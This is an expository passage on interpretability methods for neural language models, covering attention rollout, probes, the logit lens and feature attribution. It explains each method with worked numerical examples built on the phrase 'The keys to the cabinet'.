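Abnar and Zuidema used verb agreement to test how well raw attention weights, rollout and flow reflect each word's effect on a prediction. They trained a small six-layer model to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after texts such as "the key to the cabinets", and it was right 96% of the time. Then they blanked out the words one by one and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the raw weights of the last layer had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The raw weights of the first layer did nearly as well, at 0.69, presumably because the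 layers hadn't mixed the tokens yet. Rollout and flow had less of an advantage in a model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, where raw weights, rollout and flow all had correlations between 0.09 and 0.14 with a gradient-based score of word importance.

Abnar and Zuidema's model could attend to the whole text, but they warn that rollout is biased towards the start of the text in models that can't attend to later tokens. This bias can be strong. In the two-token example, adding ten more layers identical to layer 2 would raise token 1's rollout score to 0.95, although no layer after the first gave it more than 0.40.

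Rollout also cannot explain why a model chose one output over another, because it does not use the output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that an image model's rollout is the same whichever class scores highest. Likewise, "The keys to the cabinet" has the same rollout whether we want to explain "are" or "is". *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to models that generate text and compared it with its own new method on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, and the new method's was 73.7. The comparison was not independent, but the gap is large. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which builds on rollout, uses "influence" to mean only what the rollout table encodes, rather than exactly what happens to the hidden states.

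### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before attention rollout was introduced, researchers were already debating whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models simpler than today's, in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and computes a hidden state for each word. One attention layer averages these states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognizing diabetes in hospital records and answering questions about news.

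Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter. They deleted words one at a time from IMDb film reviews and compared the effects with the attention weights. The rank correlation averaged about 0.30, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On a task that involved telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradient-based scores on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. The weak agreement therefore seems to come from the mixing of words before the attention layer.

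Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different attention weights should lead to different predictions. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times without changing the hidden states, and recorded the median change in the output. For one scathing film review, in which the original weights highlighted "waste", the median change was 0.006. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead, yet the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. "Waste" and "was" can't both be mainly responsible for the prediction, which is why they consider such heat maps misleading. Diabetes was an exception, because shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot when the model had recognized the disease,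 perhaps because a few words in the record were decisive.

An example with invented numbers helps explain the result. Suppose the recurrent network has spread the evidence across three words, so that their hidden states contribute 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 to the score for "negative" before weighting. With attention weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is 2.00, and reversing the order of the weights lowers it only to 1.92. If all the evidence had stayed with the first word, as 6, 0 and 0, the same reversal would have lowered the score from 5.4 to 0.3.

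In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that a large weight marks an important input to the attention layer itself, rather than an important word in the original text. They set weights to zero, scaled up the rest to sum to 1, and reran the final layer. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases it didn't change the model's decision.

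Serrano and Smith next removed items in order of attention weight until the model's decision changed, and compared this with other orders. A gradient-based order often needed fewer removals. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. In models without this mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. They conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, but add that their test may not suit language modelling, where almost any change might alter the top word.

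*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) is the best-known reply. It accepts Jain and Wallace's correlations but objects to the adversarial weights, arguing that the model didn't compute them and that a separate search for every text leaves too much freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by giving all words equal weights. For sorting news into business and world affairs, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy in which 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They left such datasets out, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes dataset, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

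They also trained the same model several times from different random starting points, to see how much attention weights vary anyway. For the hospital records without diabetes they varied a good deal, which makes it less impressive that an adversary could change them. Then they tested whether the weights carry information that another model can use. They built a simple model that looks at each word in isolation, and supplied it with weights from elsewhere. These are its F1 scores:

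| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews, single sentences | Film reviews, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights gave the best score on three of the four datasets and came within 0.001 of the best on anaemia. The adversarial weights did better than equal weights on the two sets of hospital records, but much worse on both sets of film reviews. So the original weights mark words that matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the recurrent model relied on those weights. On IMDb, its score fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 with equal weights.

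The adversarial weights in the table came from a stricter procedure than Jain and Wallace's. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new model to match the original's predictions on every text while using different attention weights. For each text, the training minimized

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights)

where λ sets how much the second difference counts. On IMDb, they got an adversary with an F1 score of 0.906 whose weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on average, on a scale that ends at 0.69. Alternative weights therefore do exist, though less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had found. They may not exist for every task: *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from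 another.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention provides an explanation, though not the only one, and that it may be good enough for someone who wants a plausible account. They too advise caution if the aim is a faithful account. Jain and Wallace concede that the model might never produce their adversarial weights. This does little to weaken their argument under Woodward's account of causes, because an intervention doesn't have to be something that would happen by itself. When they changed the weights and held everything else fixed, the prediction stayed the same, so for those texts it didn't depend on the highlighted words having the largest weights.

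### Attention in large language models

The models in this dispute had one attention layer directly before the output. A large language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, with feed-forward networks between the layers, so the 2019 figures don't apply to it. But there are reasons to expect its attention maps to be harder to interpret.

Each attention head's weights add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. In many language models that weight goes to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called the attention sink. Škrlj and colleagues noticed something similar in BERT, where the first token stood out in most of their news documents. They suggested that training might have caused a bias, or that the first word carried a lot of meaning.

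A sink can dominate a heat map yet contribute very little, because the head multiplies each token's value list by its weight, and the map shows only the weights. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.90 and a value list of length 0.1, while "keys" has a weight of 0.10 and a value list of length 5. Their contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.50, so "keys" contributes over five times as much. But nearly all the red on the heat map would be at the first token, and a tune made from the weights would have its only high note there.

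*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines attention in a language model that was told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. Where most failures occurred, the heads gave the forbidden word no more weight when the model failed (0.011 on average) than when it succeeded (0.012), and they gave "Do not" the same average weight in both cases (0.006). The paper therefore describes attention weights as a signal of routing and not a direct indicator that the model used the information. Its figures are averages over all heads and layers, so they could have hidden the effect of one or two decisive heads.

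### Reading a property from hidden states

A probe tests for information that people can't see by looking at the numbers in a model's hidden states. Suppose a researcher wants to know if GPT-2 keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. She runs the model on a few thousand texts like "The keys to the cabinet" and stores the last token's hidden state at some layer, together with the label "singular" or "plural". She then trains a classifier to predict the label from the hidden state's 768 numbers, without changing GPT-2, and tests it on new texts. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts "plural" if the total is above zero. If its predictions are accurate, the hidden state contains the subject's grammatical number in a simple form.

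A probe might also succeed because it learned the task itself. This worry is greatest with large probes and with properties that depend mostly on the word. A probe for parts of speech, for example, could learn that "walk" is a verb and "table" a noun, and use the hidden state only to identify the word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it as assigning a random label to each word in the vocabulary, then relabeling the whole corpus accordingly, so that "walk" might be labeled an adjective everywhere it occurs. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them.

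A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a large probe gets 0.95 on parts of speech and 0.70 on the control, its selectivity is 0.25. A linear probe that gets 0.93 and 0.55 has a selectivity of 0.38.

Large probe: 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25

Linear probe: 0.93 − 0.55 = 0.38

The linear probe is slightly less accurate on the real labels but gives better evidence about the hidden states. It is much worse at memorizing, so its accuracy must come mostly from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern in real probes for parts of speech, where linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends reading probes this way and notes that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used the property or something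 irrelevant.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task used to measure selectivity is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points lower than on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, though other tests in the same paper suggested it was the most selective. Random labels may be easy to learn because hidden states contain the identity of the word, in which case a high control score doesn't come entirely from the probe.

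*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that works only by memorizing a long list scores poorly even if it is accurate.

A good control has to match the most obvious shortcut available to a probe, which isn't always the identity of the word. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes use hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The score is the AUROC,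 the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't account for their scores.

### Present but not used

Even a perfectly selective probe can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Imagine a hidden state of only two numbers. The first is +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The second does the same for the first noun. Suppose all the later layers together compute

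logit of "are" − logit of "is" = 1.8 × second number

After "The keys to the cabinet", both numbers are +1 and the model predicts "are". A probe for whether the subject is singular or plural uses the first number and is always right. After "Beside the keys the cabinet", the first number is −1 and the second is +1. The probe correctly outputs "singular", but the model still predicts "are" because its later layers don't use the first number. A researcher who saw only the probe's results would wrongly conclude that the model makes the verb agree with the subject.

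Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers and keep a lot of information about the text, so this situation should be common. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) found an example in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which sometimes transcribes noise or music as fluent sentences. They collected 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds, concentrating on sounds that Whisper had turned into coherent words. Linear probes on the part of the model that writes the text distinguished the two groups with 100% accuracy from layer 10 to layer 28. Whisper's hidden states therefore contained the information that there was no speech, even when it transcribed the sound as sentences.

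The probes may have partly recognized Whisper's phrases instead of the sound. Glazer and colleagues probed the final token, after Whisper had written the whole transcription, and other researchers have catalogued phrases that it often makes up for non-speech. Either way, an engineer could run such a probe alongside Whisper to flag suspicious transcriptions. That would pass the test of helping with a task without explaining why Whisper wrote the sentences.

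Probes can also detect more than a model's answers reveal. In the same study, a probe on Whisper's audio layers identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy. When asked for the speaker's gender, Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same audio layers, was right only 87.8% of the time. Some of the information was evidently lost between those layers and the answer, or was never used in it.

### Translating hidden states into words

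A probe can test only for a property that somebody thought of in advance. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels or training. It applies the model's last step, which normally compares the final hidden state with a list of numbers for each word, to the hidden states at earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. This can work because each layer adds its result to the hidden state it received, so the final hidden state is the sum of contributions from all layers.

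The calculation can be done by hand for a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words. Suppose the hidden state of "cabinet" at some middle layer is (3, 4). Many models first divide a hidden state by the typical size of its numbers, the root mean square, which here is √((9 + 16)/2), or 3.54. That gives (0.85, 1.13). If the lists are (1, 1) for "are", (1, −1) for "is" and (0, 1) for "door", the logits are 1.98, −0.28 and 1.13. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.65, 0.07 and 0.28, so the readout already favours "are" at this layer.

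Readouts from early layers are often nonsense, because nothing in training forces those layers to store information in the form that the last layer uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a case in which the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper's tuned lens adds a translation for each layer, trained to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Its readouts predicted the text much better than the logit lens did and were closer to the model's final output.

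Like a probe, the tuned lens may find clues in an early hidden state that the model itself doesn't use, because its translation is trained to predict the final output. The tuned lens paper tests for this and reports that the features with the most influence on the lens also influence the model. The plain logit lens avoids this problem but can miss information held in a different form, so nonsense at layer 10 doesn't show that the information is absent.

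In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to find out where models that take audio input go wrong. They asked three such models about the speaker's gender, language or emotion, or which animal was making a sound, and checked at every layer whether the right answer ranked above the other options. The share of correct readouts generally rose from layer to layer when the final answer was right, but peaked in the middle layers and then dropped when it was wrong.

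Part of this pattern follows from how Yang and colleagues sorted the recordings. They grouped them by the final answer, so the share has to end at 100% in one group and 0% in the other. With two options for gender, even random readouts in the middle layers would be right about half the time, and in the second group that share would then have to fall to 0%. The pattern is informative only in how high the peak is compared with guessing and how long before the last layer the drop begins.

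*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti et al., 2025) presents a tool that displays such readouts for people without programming skills. The user types a prompt and gets a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the most probable word at that point, with a darker blue background for higher probability. Most columns are dark at the bottom, where the readout is still the input token, and again at the top, where it has changed to the next token. The user can also colour the cells by how uncertain the readout is, or by how much the attention heads or the feed-forward network added to the hidden state. A second diagram shows these additions as streams of varying width that run up through the layers.

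In many models, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input differ from those at the output. Early hidden states are easier to read with the input lists, and late ones with the output lists. InTraVisTo therefore blends the two by default, using three parts input to one part output a quarter of the way up the model. The user can choose another blend from a menu, which may change the words shown in the cells even though the model stays the same. Brunello and colleagues decided against a tuned lens because it would restrict the tool to models for which somebody has trained one, and because they wanted to see how far a model's own input and output lists can make sense of its hidden states.

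They demonstrate the tool on an error by Mistral 7B, an open model. Asked to reverse the digits of 13843234, the model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3. In the column of the wrong 3, the probabilities became high one layer later than for the correct digits, and stayed lower. Near the top of the column, around layer 29 of 32, the output of the feed-forward network translated to "8". Brunello and colleagues suspect that the model had computed the correct digit there and failed to carry it upwards. They also note that the feed-forward network contributed 1.7% of the flow in the second picture, against at least 1.8% for the other parts of the layer, but such a small difference in a single example means very little.

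The grid alone can't confirm this suspicion, because an "8" in one cell might come from the correct computation or just from the 8 in the prompt. Brunello and colleagues therefore replaced the component for "3" in one hidden state with the component for "8" and let the model continue. It wrote 432348313, with the two digits now in the right order and an extra 3 at the end.

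## Input experiments: feature attribution and tests of its faithfulness

Anyone can change a model's input text, but replacing part of a hidden state requires access to the inside of the model. If the output changes when one word changes, the output depends on that word. Feature attribution uses this kind of evidence to score each part of the input. But words act together, so an effect can be divided among them in several defensible ways.

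### Removing one word at a time

Occlusion is the simplest method. An experimenter removes one word, runs the model again and uses the change in the output as the word's score. For "The keys to the cabinet", the output to explain is the logit difference between "are" and "is". Suppose the experimenter leaves the three small words in place and tries every combination of the two nouns:

| Nouns in the text | Logit difference |
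|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "keys" only | 2.0 |
| "cabinet" only | −1.0 |
| Both | 1.8 |

Removing "keys" lowers the difference from 1.8 to −1.0, so "keys" scores 2.8. Removing "cabinet" raises it to 2.0, so "cabinet" scores −0.2. These scores add up to 2.6, but the two nouns together raised the difference by only 1.8. On its own, "keys" contributes 2.0 and "cabinet" contributes −1.0, which makes 1.0. The other 0.8 comes from an interaction that appears only when both nouns are present, and occlusion counts it twice by including it in each noun's score.

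### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the words are the players and the logit difference is the payoff. The method adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each word changes the logit difference when it is added.

| Order | "keys" adds | "cabinet" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "keys" first | 2.0 | −0.2 |
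| "cabinet" first | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | 2.4 | −0.6 |

The scores now add up to 1.8, because each noun gets half of the interaction. For a text of n words, the Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of words other than i, |S| is the number of words in S, and v is the payoff when only those words are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

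With the logit difference as the payoff, the scores are contrastive, measuring how much each word favours one verb over the other. "Keys" favours "are" over "is" by 2.4, and "cabinet" favours "is" over "are" by 0.6. Scores for "are" alone could look different. Suppose "keys" raises the logit of "are" by 3.0 and that of "is" by 0.6, while "cabinet" raises them by 0.5 and 1.1, perhaps because any noun makes a verb more likely. The differences are still 2.4 and −0.6, but a heat map for "are" alone would show "cabinet" as evidence for "are", although it raises the logit of "is" more.

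Five words have 32 combinations, and twenty have over a million. SHAP, a widely used tool from 2017, therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of these combinations. Palikhe and colleagues list this exponential growth in computation as one of two main obstacles for language models. The other is that it is unclear what should replace a removed word.

### LIME

LIME, which dates from 2016, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input. It removes random words many times, records the outputs and looks for the linear formula that predicts them best, with more weight on texts that resemble the original. Suppose the full text has a weight of 9, a text without one of the nouns 3, and the text without either noun 1. The best formula for the four payoffs is

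predicted difference = −0.45 + 2.6 (if "keys" is present) − 0.4 (if "cabinet" is present)

so the scores are 2.6 and −0.4. Equal weights would have given 2.4 and −0.6, the same as the Shapley values. The choice of weights therefore affects the explanation, though it has nothing to do with the model. The formula also predicts 1.75 for the full text instead of 1.8. Palikhe and colleagues count such mismatches among LIME's weaknesses, together with the possibility that an absent word gets a score.

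TransSHAP is a version of SHAP for BERT that explains the model's sentiment predictions for tweets. In a comparison with LIME, users slightly preferred LIME overall but preferred some elements of TransSHAP's visualization. These preferences are evidence about how plausible users find the explanations, not about how faithful the explanations are to the model.

### Broken sentences

Deleting the first noun leaves "The to the cabinet", which is ungrammatical. A language model learns from text that people wrote for other people, so its training hardly prepares it for sentences with missing words. If the output changes after the deletion, both the missing information and the damaged grammar may contribute. Deleting "to" instead gives a rough idea of the effect of the damaged grammar, because it also breaks the sentence but leaves both nouns in place.

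Substitution avoids the problem but measures a different effect. Replacing "keys" with "key" took the logit difference from 1.8 to −1.9, a change of 3.7, whereas deleting "keys" changed it by 2.8. Both numbers are correct, because deletion compares having the word with not having it, while substitution compares the plural with the singular. With BERT, researchers can also replace the word with a special "mask" token, which stood for a missing word during training. GPT-type models normally have no such token.

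### Integrated gradients

Gradient methods use calculus instead of separate experiments. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. For text, the input numbers are those in the lists that represent the tokens before the first layer. A gradient at the actual input can be misleading because the output may have levelled off. If "keys" has already raised the probability of "are" to 0.999, strengthening "keys" slightly makes almost no difference.

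Integrated gradients therefore average the gradient along a straight line from a neutral input, the baseline, to the actual one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output, x the actual input and x′ the baseline, while α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the running example, we can let k and c stand for the presence of "keys" and "cabinet" and take any value from 0 to 1. The formula F = 2.0k − 1.0c + 0.8kc reproduces all four payoffs. Its gradient for k is 2.0 + 0.8c. Along the straight line from baseline to input, c equals α and averages 0.5, so the average gradient for k is 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4. The average gradient for c is −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6. These match the Shapley values only because the formula is simple.

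In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps, often 50. With 50 steps, at α = 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1, the scores are 2.408 and −0.592. They add up to 1.816 instead of 1.8, and this gap measures the error in the approximation. For a real token, the program computes a score for each number in the token's list and adds these scores together.

The exact scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. They divide up the difference in F between two inputs, so the baseline has the same role for the input that Miller's foil has for the output. In the example, the baseline contains neither noun. If it were "The key to the cabinet" instead, "keys" would get the whole 3.7. "Cabinet" would get 0 even if it affects the verb, because it is the same in both texts.

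Many programs use a list of zeros as the baseline, which doesn't correspond to any word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) reports a colleague's suggestion to use the "mask" token instead. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes, advises students always to justify their baseline. The notes also say that points on the straight line may not match any real word, so, as with the broken sentence, the model may be given input unlike real text. They describe a 2024 method, UDIG, that follows a curved path closer to real words, and report better results on sentiment and question answering.

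### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. At each step, LRP divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer (*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, 2019).

Suppose the logit difference of 1.8 is the sum of 3.0 from one unit and −1.2 from another. The first unit gets 80% of its input from "keys" and 20% from "cabinet", and the second gets all of its input from "cabinet".

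"keys": 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4

"cabinet": 0.2 × 3.0 − 1.2 = −0.6

The calculation needs no deletions and only one pass back through the network. But proportional shares work only where a unit adds up its inputs. An attention head multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the text. If a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 produce 2, nothing in the model determines how much of the 2 is due to the weight. Assigning half to each factor keeps the total constant, but so would other splits.

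AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) is a version of LRP with rules designed for transformers. According to *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses a closely related formulation, multiplying each input by a modified gradient is an efficient way to compute the scores. The modification changes how attention, normalization and other nonlinear steps pass the gradient back. Because people chose these rules, the scores need as much testing as any others, including when researchers play them as sound.

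### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

One widely used pair of tests removes the words that a method selected, or removes everything else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define both measures for a rationale, a set of words offered as the reason for a prediction. With p for the model's probability of its original answer,

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

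sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it should lower the probability of the model's answer, and sufficiency near zero, because the rationale alone should give nearly the same probability as the full input. Suppose the rationale is "keys" and the model gives "are" a probability of 0.60 on the full input. Removing "keys" lowers the probability to 0.15, so comprehensiveness is 0.45. Keeping only "keys" gives a probability of 0.50, so sufficiency is 0.10.

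Both measures need a fixed rationale length, because the whole text always has a perfect sufficiency of 0. They can also miss redundant evidence. In "Both keys", either word is enough to indicate a plural. If the model gives "are" the same probability when one of them is missing, the rationale "keys" has a comprehensiveness of 0, although the model may use the word whenever "both" is absent. For a single word, comprehensiveness is the same as occlusion with probability as the output, so occlusion will always find the word with the highest comprehensiveness. This doesn't make it the best explanation. Both measures also have the problem of broken sentences, especially sufficiency, which may leave only scattered words.

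ERASER is a collection of seven datasets for comparing rationales. The average length of their inputs ranges from 16 tokens for the sentence pairs in e-SNLI to 4,761 tokens for the articles in Evidence Inference, a dataset of questions about the results of clinical trials. For each dataset, people marked the passages that support the right answer, and doctors did some of this work for Evidence Inference. The annotators agreed fairly well on the six datasets with agreement figures, where Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) was between 0.62 and 0.85.

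DeYoung and colleagues compare a model's rationale with a human one by dividing the number of words the two share by the number of words that appear in either. They count a match if the result is above 0.5. If a person marked "The keys" and a method picked "keys", the result would be exactly 0.5, which doesn't count as a match. They use this overlap to measure plausibility, and the two deletion measures are meant to capture faithfulness. They don't claim that these are the best measures of either, and they call their ranking a "results board" rather than a leaderboard.

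### The random-weights check

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a less demanding test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If a model's weights change, an explanation of what it learned should change too. For the formula f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. The researchers replaced a deep network's trained weights with random numbers and compared the heat maps before and after. They did this for all layers at once, layer by layer until no trained weights remained, or in a single layer while the others stayed trained. In a separate check, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so it could not learn a meaningful relationship between inputs and labels.

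The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two methods for image models, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produce maps that don't depend on the model's weights or training data. Such a map may neatly outline a bird in the picture even if the network can't recognize birds. Integrated gradients did better in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). For an image classifier, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomization fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized, and stayed there as more layers were randomized.

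*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains little besides a single object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it. The paper used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained networks to recognize one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these pictures, and its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. Failing the original check therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is faithful, because a score can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what the model does with a word.

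### When the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they had run into explanations that disagreed in their daily work. The example of the keys shows a mild form of this:

| Method | "keys" | "cabinet" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2.8 | −0.2 | 2.6 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 2.6 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
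| Shapley values | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients, no nouns in the baseline | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients, "key" in the baseline | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 |

Both methods score "keys" higher, but they differ on whether "cabinet" matters at all. They can differ more on "Both keys". If either word alone gives a logit difference of 2.0 and both together also give 2.0, occlusion scores both words 0, while the Shapley values are 1.0 each. Occlusion correctly shows that the model needs only one of the two words, and the Shapley values correctly show that the words together made a difference. A user who knows which question to ask can choose between the methods, but two unlabelled heat maps would look contradictory.

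*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods give similar explanations of them. This might make the explanations easier to use, but it changes the model that needed explaining, and similar explanations can still be wrong.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, as "both" and "keys" do, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that use the features differently. If one training run produces a model that relies on "both" and the next produces one that relies on "keys", a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. The paper works this out for models of tabular data and includes a machine-checked proof. Whether a particular language model meets the proof's conditions remains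 an empirical question.

### Same scores, different behaviour

Shapley values leave out information that a user may need. Suppose another model gives a logit difference of 3.5 with only "keys", 0.5 with only "cabinet", and, like the original model, 0 with neither and 1.8 with both. Its Shapley values are also 2.4 for "keys" and −0.6 for "cabinet". But without "keys" this model still prefers "are", by 0.5, while the original model switches to "is". A user therefore can't tell from the Shapley values which verb either model prefers when "keys" is missing.

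*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

Suppose a user wants to decide from a score whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. Specificity is the probability that the user accepts "it rises" when that is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the output falls, both for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

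specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for each, so the scores can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. If the feature and the output are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, completeness fixes the feature's score at 1. The score is the same whether the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 or climbs to 2 halfway and falls back to 1. But at the input, a small increase in the feature raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second.

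The theorem requires that the feature can vary around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. The family of possible models must include models that behave alike near the input and differently elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size but not of purely linear models. The user must also have no further knowledge about the model or its training. Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for continuous features and say that it extends to discrete ones with more than a few values. A word that is only present or absent has too few values, but a position in a text that any of 50,257 tokens could fill has enough, so a high score for "keys" seems to offer no guarantee about how the output would change if "key" or "locks" replaced it.

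Worst cases might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used the attribution scores to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. For integrated gradients, a baseline of zeros was generally worse than one of minimum values, though nobody could have known this in advance.

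Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival in the model. The theorem shows that this inference isn't safe in general. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to catch over 90% of models that are sensitive to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms. By their formula, a single feature would need only five runs, and one run is enough to check whether "key" would give "is".

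### Layer-wise scores for text classifiers

Some newer methods try to show how a word's importance develops across the model's layers. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, combine integrated gradients with a calculation like attention rollout. At every layer, their method computes integrated gradients for the hidden states, using 50 steps from a baseline. It multiplies the resulting word scores by the gradient of the chosen class with respect to each attention weight, averages over the heads and then combines the layers as rollout does. Because the gradients are computed for a particular class, the result can differ between two possible answers, unlike with plain rollout.

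The amount of computation grows with the number of layers. BERT's base version has 12, so one explanation takes about 600 forward and backward passes. The extra steps also mean that completeness no longer holds exactly. The setting λ is meant to balance the attention gradients against the word scores. Mersha and Kalita use λ = 1 throughout and describe it as balanced, but in their formula this value removes the term that contains only the word scores.

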